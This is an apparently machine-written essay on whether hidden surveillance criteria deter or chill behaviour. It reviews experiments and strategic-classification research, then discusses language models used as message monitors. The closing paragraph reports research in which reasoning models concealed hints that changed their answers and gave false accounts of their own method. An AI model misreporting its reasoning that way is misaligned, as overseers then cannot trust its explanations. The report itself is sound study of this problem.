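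Drivers earn 50 points for not speeding and 100 × (0.9 − the monitoring on that road) points for speeding, so speeding is the better choice when monitoring is below 0.4 and the worse choice when it is above 0.4. With monitoring of 0.3, for example, speeding earns 60 points. In one version of the game, drivers receive these points for certain. In the other, the points are the percentage chance of winning 100 points, so with monitoring of 0.3, a driver has a 60% chance of winning by speeding and a 50% chance by not speeding.

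In some rounds the driver sees the monitoring on each road, and in others only the total for both. If the total is 1.0, one road might have monitoring of 0.1, where speeding earns 80, and the other 0.9, where it earns nothing. A driver who sees only the total knows the rule and the penalty for getting caught, but not how closely the officer is watching each road. Drivers are in a similar position when they know that a police force has unmarked cars but not where they are.

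The game needs two roads because, with only one, a driver could infer from hidden monitoring that there was probably too little of it, and speed. The officer loses points for monitoring, so an officer who wants to prevent speeding will do only enough to deter the driver, and one who is doing that much gains by announcing it. The same reasoning might apply to an agency that refuses to say how often it checks people, but only if the public knows what the agency wants and what its checks cost.

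The table gives the percentage of drivers who choose not to speed, calculated from the curves that Calford and DeAngelo fitted to the drivers' choices. When the monitoring is visible, it is the same on both roads, and when it is hidden, the figure is the average for the two roads.

| Monitoring per road | Average points from speeding | Certain points, visible | Certain points, hidden | Chance of points, visible | Chance of points, hidden |
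|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 0% | 25% | 6% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 48% |

Hiding the monitoring made drivers more cautious when there was little of it and less cautious when there was a lot. The paper's introduction reverses this pattern, but its estimates and results section agree on the direction given here.

Calford and DeAngelo suggest two explanations. The first is that people may avoid unknown odds when they expect a gain and accept them when they expect a loss, as psychologists have often found with ordinary gambles. When monitoring is light, a driver who speeds expects to beat the safe 50 points, and not knowing the split puts that gain at risk. When monitoring is heavy, speeding is a losing choice on average, but a driver who doesn't know the split can hope to pick the lightly monitored road.

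The other explanation is that some people dislike unknown odds and others enjoy them. Nearly all drivers hold back when they can see that monitoring is heavy, so hiding its level can change only the behaviour of those who enjoy unknown odds. Nearly all drivers speed when they can see that monitoring is light, so hiding its level then can change only the behaviour of those who dislike unknown odds. Snow and Warren had derived much the same split for taxpayers in *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*. In their theory, uncertainty about the chance of an audit raises compliance among people who dislike unknown odds and lowers it among people who like them. Because the tax authority cannot tell the two groups apart, Snow and Warren doubt that it would gain by keeping the odds uncertain.

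A third possibility is that drivers with less information choose more randomly, which would pull the percentage who hold back towards 50 in every case. The results fit this when the points were certain, but less well when there was only a chance of points. In that case, the visible and hidden curves cross where about 34% of drivers hold back, whereas random choice would make them cross at 50%.

The officers also did worse when they hid their monitoring. In some rounds they earned more if the driver did not speed, but they lost points by monitoring more heavily to deter drivers who would take a chance. In other rounds they earned more by catching speeders, and they had to monitor less or the cautious drivers would stop speeding and pay no fines. When officers could choose, they revealed their monitoring in 64% to 74% of rounds. Calford and DeAngelo conclude that a police force that wants safer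 roads should use marked cars.

That advice may not hold when the stakes are higher. When the monitoring level was 0.5, the difference between speeding and not speeding was 10 points, worth nine cents in one version and twelve in the other. The drivers also knew the monitoring levels on their screens were true, whereas people may not believe an agency's account of its own surveillance.

### Unknown audit rates and uncertain fines

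According to Calford and DeAngelo, an earlier experiment by DeAngelo and Charness (2012) found that people broke a rule less often when they were unsure how it would be enforced. Some participants knew which enforcement regime they would face and others did not, but the expected cost of a violation was the same. A regime might mean frequent checks with small fines or rare checks with large ones. The two experiments are consistent if enforcement in the earlier one was light enough that many participants would otherwise have gained by breaking the rule, since hiding the monitoring also made drivers more cautious when enforcement was that light.

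Hiding the odds may also stop people from reacting when the odds change. Salmon and Shniderman (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, ran an experiment about paying tax. When participants knew the probability of punishment, they adjusted to changes in it about as much as standard economic theory predicts, but they hardly adjusted when the probability was ambiguous. The experiment also provided at best weak evidence that people dislike unknown odds, and Salmon and Shniderman doubt that an authority could use such a dislike to improve compliance.

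Suppose a tax office doubles its audits from 5% of returns to 10%. Some taxpayers will start to declare more income if they know both figures, but if they have only a vague idea of the odds, most will carry on as before and the office will catch more of them. This supports the earlier point about Daymude and colleagues' model, that an authority gains little by tightening a limit people cannot see.

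In these laboratory games, the experimenter limits what participants can reasonably imagine, but people outside the laboratory can be badly wrong. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014) note that taxpayers' guesses of how often they are audited are often wrong by a factor of ten or so. If people guess too high, that could help explain why so many of them pay. Someone who thinks the tax office audits one return in ten when it audits one in a hundred would probably become less careful if the office published the true figure. A worker who imagines that software reads every message might likewise relax on learning that it samples a few. The effect of secrecy therefore depends partly on what people believe when they don't have the facts, regardless of how they feel about unknown odds.

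An operator can also hide the penalty for a violation. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* (2020) reports an experiment on lying, motivated by firms that want honest employees without spending much on monitoring. The experiment varied what participants knew about the fine for getting caught. Telling them only the minimum fine, or only the maximum, deterred lying better than telling them exactly what to expect. Participants had a 20% chance of being checked, and no fine exceeded the most they could earn from the task.

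People told only the minimum penalty may imagine something much worse, and people told only the maximum may fixate on it. Either reaction would make a partly hidden penalty seem larger than it is. But participants knew that lying was the offence, so they knew how to avoid the penalty. An employee who knows that anyone the company's software flags will face "serious consequences", but not what it flags, doesn't know how to avoid them.

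### A yellow light

In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) made the rule itself unclear. They asked 1,620 Americans to move a circle on a screen to a traffic light and then across a finish line. Each participant started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second until they finished. The instructions said that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, and that nobody would punish them for breaking it.

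The light turned green after 12 seconds. Someone who drove through the red light after two seconds kept about 10 points (50p) more than someone who waited. Even so, 58% of participants waited for green.

For other participants, the light turned yellow after nine seconds and green after 12. Only 39% waited for green. The share who went through on red did not change, so the extra rule-breakers had waited seven seconds at the light and then left on yellow to save the last three points, or 15p. They seem to have wanted to respect the rule but interpreted it in their own favour at the first opportunity.

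Molleman and colleagues also showed some participants what an earlier player had done. Without a yellow light, compliance fell from 58% to 47% if the earlier player had gone straight through on red, and to 39% if that player had left after nine seconds. Seeing a player who waited for green made little difference (64%). The yellow light alone also lowered compliance to about 39%, and combining it with a player who left after nine seconds lowered it no further, probably because the same people took whichever excuse was available.

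A separate group of 1,606 people rated how socially acceptable each choice was. They disapproved less of leaving after nine seconds if the light had turned yellow by then. They also expected more people to break the rule after seeing somebody else do so. Molleman and colleagues conclude that ambiguity weakens the social norm that supports the rule.

The experiment tests a vague rule rather than a secret one. Molleman and colleagues hid nothing from the participants, who all read the rule and watched an animation of the light sequence before they started. Of the things a watched person may not know, the experiment comes closest to hiding the criteria, because people could argue about whether yellow counted, although a strict reader would say that yellow is not green.

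The absence of punishment limits even more what the experiment can show about surveillance. Participants' only reasons to wait were conscience and respect for rules, and a yellow light can weaken those but gives nobody a new reason to be careful. In the worked example, a speaker who would lose nothing for crossing the limit says everything they think, whether or not they know where the limit is. People under surveillance also have to consider how the watcher will judge their conduct. Someone who left on yellow in the experiment might well wait for green in front of a police car if the police decided afterwards whether yellow was allowed.

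### An algorithm that paid people in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use apps that turn data on how people use their phones into a credit score. At the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install it. The app recorded when people called and texted, which apps they used, where they were and how they charged their phones, but not what they said or wrote.

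Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people whose phone use resembled that of a certain type of person. In one kind of weekly challenge, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app judged from their phone use that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people whose phone use looked like that of an intelligent person.

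In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight randomly chose which participants would see how the app judged them. Some learned only that it would use their calls, texts and apps. Others also saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed how much they would earn if they made more calls or sent fewer texts. One example formula starts at 200 shillings, subtracts one for every ten texts sent and another for every ten evening texts, and adds five for every ten calls made. A participant who could not see this formula and sent more texts to seem busy would have lost money.

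The experiment was also designed to keep people from carrying knowledge from one week to the next. Nobody who had seen the formula for a type of person later received the hidden version of the same challenge. Everyone had to sign up for the week before learning which challenge they had, so the promise of a formula could not affect who signed up.

People who saw the formula changed the behaviour it counted, which made the app's judgements less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues put the average loss of accuracy at 23% for formulas produced by standard machine learning. That figure does not show what people did when the formula was hidden. Some may have made no effort, and others may have tried tricks that did not work, like the freelancers who never found out what raised their scores.

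Participants would have struggled to guess how a rich or clever person uses a phone, because rich and poor participants used theirs in much the same way. Before anyone had a reason to change their behaviour, a formula based on three kinds of phone use accounted for less than 2% of the differences in people's incomes and less than 1% of the differences in their scores on an intelligence test.

Björkegren and colleagues then built a formula that would still work after people had read it. To measure how hard each behaviour is to fake, they first paid people a randomly chosen amount in some weeks for one behaviour, such as sending texts. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts, while each extra cent per person called in working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5.

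Björkegren and colleagues assumed that faking takes more trouble the further people move from their normal habits. If a formula pays *b* cents for each extra text and faking *d* extra texts takes trouble equivalent to *c* × *d*² / 2 cents, a person does best by sending *b* / *c* extra texts. They estimate *c* at about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. Paying one cent for each extra text or call therefore leads to about 29 extra texts (1 / 0.035) but only about two extra calls (1 / 0.48).

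Faking reduces accuracy because some people find it easier than others. If every participant sent 29 extra texts, the researchers could subtract 29 from everyone's count. But Björkegren and colleagues estimate that people at the 90th percentile of ability to fake find it 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th. If someone at the 10th percentile sends 20 extra texts, someone at the 90th sends 50, and a formula that pays a cent per text gives the second person 30 cents more even if their incomes are the same.

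A standard program chooses the weights that best fit how people behaved before they knew the formula. The researchers' program predicts how people will respond to each possible set of weights, and chooses the set it predicts will fit best after they respond. It shifts weight from texts, which are easy to fake, to behaviour that is hard to fake. Its weights fit people's original behaviour slightly less well, but fit their behaviour much better once people know the weights.

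In the 2020 draft, disclosure reduced the accuracy of these sturdier formulas by about 8%, compared with 23% for the standard ones. The 2026 paper predicts that disclosing the income formula raises the typical error of the standard version from $3.57 to $3.88, and that of the sturdier one only from $3.58 to $3.59. These predictions come from the researchers' model of how people respond, so they are less direct evidence than the payments themselves, but they suggest that an operator can publish a well-designed formula with very little loss of accuracy.

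The experiment is a limited guide to how people behave when they fear a secret score. The researchers paid everyone at least 50 shillings for taking part, so participants could gain money but not lose any, and had no reason to stay off the phone in case a call counted against them. They had also chosen to install the app, which people who dislike surveillance would probably have refused to do.

An employer could adapt the design to an AI system that reads staff messages and flags some of them. As in the variation on Karpa's experiment suggested earlier, only some people would see the list of what counts, but here everyone would risk a real penalty, such as losing part of a bonus. The employer would have to randomise whole offices rather than individuals, because colleagues would show each other the list. One of the simpler challenges in Kenya already included a penalty, taking three shillings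 off a base payment for every call someone received in working hours, but the researchers told participants about the deduction.

### Do hidden rules add caution?

The table compares the experiments by what participants did not know.

| What was unknown | Experiment | What participants had to guess | Effect of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone is watching | Calford and DeAngelo | Which road had more monitoring | More caution under light monitoring, less under heavy |
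| Whether anyone is watching | Salmon and Shniderman | The chance of punishment | Little reaction when the chance changed |
| Whether anyone is watching, and what will follow | DeAngelo and Charness | The enforcement regime | Fewer violations |
| What will follow | *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* | The exact fine | Less lying |
| What counts against you (vague, not secret) | Molleman and colleagues | Whether yellow was good enough | More rule-breaking |
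| What counts (for a reward) | Björkegren and colleagues | The formula | Less successful faking |

The worked example predicted that people would be bold when the loss from a penalty was below 7 and cautious when it was above 7. That threshold also depends on the chance of being caught. If the government caught only half of those who crossed the limit, the loss would have to reach 14 before a person who goes by the average result became cautious.

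The prediction about light penalties has some support. Vagueness led to more rule-breaking in the traffic-light task, which had no penalty, and in Feldman and Teichman's surveys, where the penalties were hypothetical. But Bedi's reviewers, who risked a real $2, were slightly cautious, which is evidence against the prediction. So is the experiment on lying, though it hid the fine and not the rule.

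The prediction about heavy penalties is almost untested. Hiding heavy monitoring made drivers bolder in Calford and DeAngelo's game, which appears to contradict the prediction. But heavy monitoring in that game meant a penalty was likely, not large, and the drivers lost only a few cents.

The speeding game also could not have detected over-compliance. Drivers could only speed or not speed, so even someone very frightened of hidden patrols could do no more than obey the rule. It had no equivalent of the permitted speech that a cautious speaker gives up in the worked example. Nor did the traffic-light task, where waiting longer than necessary would only have lost points. An experiment that counts violations can show whether secrecy makes people bolder, but it will miss most chilling effects, which involve lawful conduct.

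The evidence that secrecy makes people more cautious when penalties are heavy therefore comes mainly from outside the laboratory. Examples include the professor who cancelled a trip to see his dying brother and the families in Xinjiang who stopped taking calls from abroad. None of these cases allows a comparison with similar people under a published rule.

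## Do published criteria make a system easier to evade?

Publishing criteria makes a system easier to evade if people can fake what it measures with little effort or money and faking it leads to wrong decisions. Many criteria do not meet both conditions. Hiding criteria can also cause errors, because honest people then don't know how to show that they qualify.

Governments and companies often defend secrecy by saying that people would otherwise game the system. NYU Law's *Inner Workings* lists tax audits, counter-terrorism, credit scoring and life insurance among the areas where they make this argument, and the British welfare department makes it about its fraud model. The Kenyan phone experiment gives the argument some support, because showing people the formula made the app's judgements less accurate.

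### Gaming a published cut-off

*Strategic classification* is the mathematical study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour in response to them. A classifier here is any rule that sorts people into two groups, such as applicants who get a loan and those who do not. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, models this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant, who represents the people being judged, changes the facts that Jury sees whenever passing is worth the effort. Jury aims to classify people by what they were like before they changed anything, and it can allow for their response when it chooses the rule.

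Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1, and only people above 0.6 are likely to repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to 0.2 with tricks such as opening another credit card, which don't make them more likely to repay. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 0.6, everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 uses these tricks and passes. If it publishes 0.8 instead, applicants between 0.6 and 0.8 raise their scores and pass, but nobody below 0.6 can reach the cut-off, so the lender sorts everyone correctly even though they all know the rule.

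Suppose a lender hides its cut-off of 0.8 and people guess that it is 0.6. Qualified applicants who score between 0.6 and 0.8 think they have already passed, so they don't try to raise their scores and the lender rejects them.

| Cut-off | What people think it is | Whom the lender misjudges | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, published | 0.6 | Unqualified people between 0.4 and 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.8, published | 0.8 | Nobody | 0% |
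| 0.8, hidden | 0.6 | Qualified people between 0.6 and 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8, hidden | 0.79 | Qualified people between 0.6 and 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8, hidden | 0.9 | Qualified people between 0.6 and 0.7 | 10% |

A guess of 0.79 is almost right but does no better than a guess of 0.6, because people raise their scores only to 0.79 and still fall short. In practice, many would aim a little above their guess, and those able to raise their scores that far would reach the cut-off. If the guess is 0.9, people who score between 0.6 and 0.7 think the cut-off is out of reach and do not try.

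The published cut-off of 0.8 is accurate, but half of the qualified applicants have to make an effort that proves nothing about them. Researchers use the term *social burden* for the average effort that qualified people must make to pass.

### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the error rate when an operator hides a rule minus the error rate when it publishes the same rule. For the lender with a cut-off of 0.8 and applicants who guess 0.6, this difference is 20 percentage points.

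Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a rule raises its error rate if doing so changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges. In their model, everyone whose outcome changes would have passed under the published rule but fails under the hidden one. Some of them are unqualified, so failing them corrects a mistake, but these corrections can't outnumber the published rule's mistakes. Suppose the published rule misjudges 5% of people and hiding it causes another 12% to fail. At most 5 points of those failures are corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

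Hiding the rule can also reduce the lender's error. For example, if the lender uses a cut-off of 0.6 and publishes it, the error is 20%. If it hides the cut-off and people guess 0.5, those who game the score raise it only to 0.5 and are rejected, so the lender sorts everyone correctly. Ghalme and colleagues also simulated a population for which hiding the rule reduced the error no matter how much people learned about it.

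An operator could use secrecy well if it knew what people guessed about the rule. But operators that keep a rule secret usually have to guess what people believe about it, so secrecy makes people's responses harder to predict.

Ghalme and colleagues tested their model on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where individuals lend to each other. Simulated applicants tried to work out a hidden rule from other people's results. When they had few results to learn from, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 results each, hiding the rule still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

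Secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few contacts. They had little to learn from, and about half of the qualified ones who would have passed under a published rule failed. In one simulation based on real friendships on the site, a woman would have got her loan with her original application, but she changed it because lenders had refused all but one of her contacts, and she failed.

The test used real loan requests but not real responses from applicants. It treated Prosper's credit grades, rather than repayment records, as the correct answers, so it measured how well a rule reproduces those grades. The results are better evidence that small misunderstandings can cause large errors than of how large those errors are in real lending.

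Keeping criteria secret can also fail because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected people's credit records to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company.

### When the operator keeps changing the rule

The lender in the example has a fixed cut-off. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) instead studies a decision-maker that judges people one at a time and revises its rule as it learns from its mistakes. If the decision-maker hides its current rule, people respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, much as students plan around last year's admission cut-offs.

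Hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes the decision-maker can make in the worst case. The multiplier depends on how long people remember old rules and how many different kinds of people can make themselves look the same. If people give each rule 90% as much weight as the one that replaced it, the multiplier can be about 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

When the current rule is secret, people who cannot pass it may alter their records anyway, because an outdated rule makes it seem worthwhile. The decision-maker sees only the altered records, so it learns less about these people. When it publishes the current rule, those who cannot pass have no reason to alter anything.

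These are worst-case results, and real operators may do much better. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would sort everyone correctly. An operator that used this rule from the start would make no mistakes whether or not it hid the rule, so the penalty applies to operators that are still learning. These probably include the freelancing platform that kept revising its score and any operator that regularly retrains its system.

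### When some vagueness helps

Operators can also publish part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models people who start with beliefs about which rule an operator uses. The operator may narrow those beliefs but may not lie. For example, an employer might tell job candidates that an interview will cover lists and binary trees, two ways of organising data.

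Partial disclosure can be better than either extreme. Suppose a regulator has set the lender's cut-off at 0.7:

- *Full disclosure.* Unqualified people between 0.5 and 0.6 raise their scores and pass, an error of 10%.
- *No disclosure.* Applicants think the cut-off could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Raising a score by 0.1 then improves the chance of passing by only 20 percentage points, which isn't worth the trouble. Nobody moves, and qualified people between 0.6 and 0.7 fail, again an error of 10%.
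- *Partial disclosure.* The lender truthfully says that the cut-off is between 0.65 and 0.8. Applicants between 0.6 and 0.8 raise their scores to 0.8 to be safe, while those below 0.6 decide that it would cost too much. The lender sorts everyone correctly.

The vague announcement works because it makes people behave as if the cut-off were 0.8. A lender free to choose its own cut-off could get the same effect by publishing 0.8.

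Sometimes hiding the rule completely works best. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people who score at least 1.9 are qualified, and anyone would raise their score by up to 1 to be certain of passing. The best published pass mark is 2, but everyone above 1 can reach it, so the operator misjudges 45% of people. If the operator instead hides the mark of 2, people might think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Unqualified people then don't raise their scores to 2, because the extra effort isn't worth improving their chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Qualified people are close enough to 2 that they do, and only they pass. But this works only if people happen to hold those beliefs.

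The best policy also depends on which mistakes matter most. Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure minimises wrongful rejections when people differ only in a single score. For avoiding wrongful passes, disclosing nothing is at least as good as disclosing everything. An agency that cares only about catching every fraudster therefore has some reason to prefer secrecy, while one that cares most about not penalising innocent people should publish its cut-off.

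*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about partial disclosure without assuming that people know any odds. In its model, the operator announces several possible rules and privately uses one. People change their behaviour only if doing so guarantees that they pass under every rule. For example, a firm might say that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who want to be certain of passing must prepare for both, which is easier for those who are already good at both.

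In a simulation designed to suit this approach, accuracy was 88.4% with one published rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. In another, the burden on qualified people first fell and then rose as the operator added possible rules. Hikri and Rosenfeld also used American census data to predict who had a job, simulating how people would respond to the rule. Designing the rule and the vagueness together improved accuracy up to a point. When they trained a rule for full publication and then made it vague, accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than chance. An operator that designs a system for openness and later withholds the details could therefore do much worse than one that stays open.

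Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that everyone prepares for the worst case, but laboratory evidence suggests that many people do not. A candidate who studies only one topic and hopes it comes up could pass an interview that the firm designed to be safe from cramming.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in India

The strongest field evidence for secrecy comes from Rajasthan, in northern India. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of roadside breath tests, run with the police there in 2010 and 2011. In the main phase, 123 of 183 police stations took part, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. Some stations always set up their checkpoint on the road that the police chief thought best for catching drunk drivers. Others moved it at random among the three best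 roads. The remaining stations served as a comparison group.

Rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 35% and nighttime deaths by 36%, though the figure for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The paper's abstract lists reductions of 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but in the main text these are averages for both kinds.

Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The more often the police held these checkpoints, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night, while the number caught at rotating checkpoints held steady. Accidents did not clearly fall around the fixed checkpoints, so many drunk drivers had probably changed their route instead of staying sober.

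But avoidance was not complete. At the end of the campaign, police tested drivers on the second-best road in every area. In areas with fixed checkpoints, where police had never checked that road before, they caught 32% fewer drunk drivers on it than in the comparison areas. Drivers who had seen a checkpoint on one road may have suspected that there were others.

The trial is good evidence that an authority should not let offenders predict where it will look, but it doesn't support keeping the criteria secret. Drivers knew that drink-driving was illegal, so they could avoid a fine by staying sober even if they didn't know where the checkpoints were. Drivers whom software flags for an unexplained travel pattern don't know what to change to avoid being flagged.

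The trial also did not test announcements. Banerjee and colleagues considered publicising the campaign in some randomly chosen areas, but could not be sure the news would reach every driver. Their model suggests that the best campaign, given what drivers believed at the start, would have lasted 100 days and convinced them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had started with accurate beliefs about the police's plans, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the favourite road.

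### Three tests for disclosure

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, challenge the claim that operators must keep algorithms secret to prevent gaming. They ask how closely a criterion relates to what the operator wants to know, how easily people can change it, and whether the changes lead to mistaken decisions. They argue that even after substantial disclosure, people can game decisions only in a narrow range of situations, and that "blanket claims that disclosure will lead to gaming are over-blown".

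Their tests give different answers for different criteria.

| Criterion | Relation to what the operator wants to know | How easily people can change it | What happens if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying earlier debts on time, for a loan | Close | With effort | The lender gets a more reliable borrower |
| Opening another credit card, for a loan | Loose | Easily | Some risky applicants get loans |
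| Age, in a benefit-fraud model | Loose | Not at all | Nothing, unless people use false identities |
| Driving a rental car on a back road, for a border stop | Loose | Easily | Some smugglers escape notice |

A lender loses little by publishing its criteria about debts and age. Publishing the one about credit cards would be a problem, but the lender can raise its cut-off or, as in Kenya, give more weight to behaviour that is harder to fake.

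The case for secrecy is much better for the rental car, because smugglers could borrow a different car if they knew the criterion, and officers might then miss a serious crime. But a smuggling gang that sends many cars can learn about the criteria from which ones the police stop. An ordinary driver, like the poorly connected loan applicants, has only their own few trips to learn from. Secrecy may therefore confuse innocent people for longer than it confuses organised criminals. How much longer would depend on how often the police stop cars and change the criteria, and nobody seems to have measured this.

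Publishing the rental-car criterion could do harm even if no criminal read it, because it would show innocent people which lawful acts to avoid, as the New York police's list of supposed signs of radicalisation did. Disclosing which factors a system ignores carries less risk. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells clients it ignores collateral, the property a borrower pledges as security. A welfare office could similarly say that it does not look at bank records, which would reassure honest claimants and tell fraudsters only which precaution they can skip.

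### Costs that error rates leave out

Models of strategic classification count wrong decisions but not the lawful conduct that people give up. If someone no longer visits a cousin near the border and the police therefore never stop them, the model counts that as a correct decision.

Suppose a system watches 10,000 drivers, of whom 10 are smugglers. If the police publish the criteria, four smugglers escape and everyone else drives as before. If the police keep the criteria secret, only one smuggler escapes, but 500 innocent drivers give up trips they wanted to make. Secrecy produces fewer errors, one instead of four, but that count doesn't include the lost trips. Whether secrecy is the better policy depends on how much those 500 trips matter compared with catching three more smugglers.

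Social burden comes closer, because it includes the effort qualified people make to pass. But it doesn't include the value of whatever they stop doing to stay safe, and the usual models leave out people who quit the system altogether.

In the Rajasthan trial, checkpoints reduced traffic on the roads where police set them up by much more than drunk drivers could explain, since drunk drivers probably made up only 2% to 3% of it. Banerjee and colleagues do not know who the other drivers were. Some may have feared being caught for another offence, such as driving without a licence, and others may have wanted to avoid delays or harassment. These drivers stayed away even though the purpose of the checkpoints was not secret, so publishing the criteria would not have brought all of them back.

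## What should the operators of powerful AI systems disclose?

Operators should tell people what counts against them and what the consequences can be. When they act against someone, they should explain why and offer a way to appeal. Announcing only that monitoring exists helps least and may do harm, because it closely resembles the reminders that made people hold back in experiments. If the criteria are lawful acts or opinions, publishing them doesn't solve the problem, and the case for dropping them is stronger.

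### Five objects of disclosure

An operator can disclose that monitoring exists, what data it uses, what criteria it applies, what the consequences are, and, for an individual decision, the reasons and how to appeal. Each of these disclosures affects behaviour differently, so making one does not make up for withholding the others.

Telling people that monitoring exists is the hardest of these disclosures to justify by its effects. A banner warning that "your messages may be monitored" gives people much the same information as Karpa's reminder in Kazakhstan, so an operator that adds one out of respect for its users may well make some of them hold back.

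Keeping surveillance secret does not solve the problem either. The activists in Romero's UN study changed their behaviour when they only suspected surveillance. People also can't challenge a judgement they don't know about, and they often don't know, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of members of both houses of the British Parliament. The case for notice therefore rests on people's right to object. The effect of notice on behaviour is a reason to add the other four kinds of information, since someone who learns only that they are being watched has to imagine the rest. We can only guess whether the additions would undo the chilling effect, because the reminder experiments did not test this.

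Telling people what data a system uses helps most when it rules something out, as when a welfare office says it does not look at bank records. But people also have to believe the statement, and Karpa's respondents could not check his assurance about encryption. An operator could make such a promise more credible by letting outsiders inspect the system.

Publishing the criteria should help people who fear a severe penalty to stop over-complying, and work on the price of opacity showed that it can also prevent errors. It helps least when the criteria describe lawful conduct, as the New York police's supposed signs of radicalisation did, because people can use the information only by giving up that conduct.

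Disclosing the consequences without the criteria can backfire. Suppose the speaker in the worked example would lose 5 for crossing the hidden limit but imagines a loss of 8, and so retreats to 0.3. If the government corrects only the speaker's estimate of the penalty, the speaker goes to 1 and is certain to be penalized. If it also publishes the limit, the speaker stops at 0.6, which is better for both of them. Vagueness about the fine deterred lying in the experiment described earlier, so an operator interested only in deterrence has a reason to stay vague, unless people are also giving up things the operator never meant to forbid.

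Reasons and appeals matter because systems make mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). But operators give individual reasons only to people they have acted against. A professor who withholds an article never receives a decision, so nobody has to explain anything to her. Even prompt and honest individual explanations therefore cannot replace published criteria.

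### When a language model does the watching

A *language model* is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained on a huge amount of text to interpret and produce language. An operator can turn one into a monitor by writing an instruction in ordinary words, such as "flag any message in which the writer plans to hurt someone". The model processes each message, flags it or not, and can add a sentence explaining why. Older software matched keywords or added up points for listed features, and left the interpretation to people.

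Surveillance used to be limited by how much data people could interpret. Ball (2026) writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the NSA was collecting far more than it could analyse when Snowden leaked its documents. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s coverage of the leaks, argues that existing language models could combine scattered records about a protest and advise the police in real time on whom to arrest. His scenario is hypothetical, though he based the article on conversations with current and former police and intelligence staff.

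A language model's criteria are partly in its written instructions and partly in its *weights*, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read the operator's written policy each time they judge a message, so the operator can change the rule by editing the text. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers instead wrote lists of permitted and forbidden subjects, had a language model generate example conversations from them, and trained a filter on the examples.

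In both designs an operator could publish the text, and people would learn something useful from it, but not how the model treats a borderline case. Someone who types "I could kill my brother for this" has probably not planned anything, but a policy that forbids threats doesn't settle whether the model will treat the message as one. That depends on the model's weights, and nobody can read the answer off them. A vague law raises a similar difficulty, except that judges publish decisions, and people can gradually learn from these what the law means.

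Publishing the policy also reveals less that people can exploit than publishing the formula did in the Kenyan phone experiment, where participants could earn more simply by moving a number up or down. Someone planning an attack who reads that the system looks for plans of violence learns little they had not guessed, and still has to find wording that the model misses. A list of test messages that the model wrongly passed would help them much more. The case for secrecy is therefore weaker for the policy than for detailed test results.

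A model update can change the criteria even when the published policy stays the same. Suppose an operator checks a million messages a day, and its old and new models each flag 1% of them, or 10,000. If the two models agree on 8,000, the new one flags 2,000 messages a day that the old one would have passed. The overall flagging rate stays at 1%, so it doesn't reveal the change. An operator could rerun a fixed set of test messages after each update and announce which kinds of message the new model treats differently.

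The model's stated reason may also be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. Other Anthropic researchers looked inside a smaller Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

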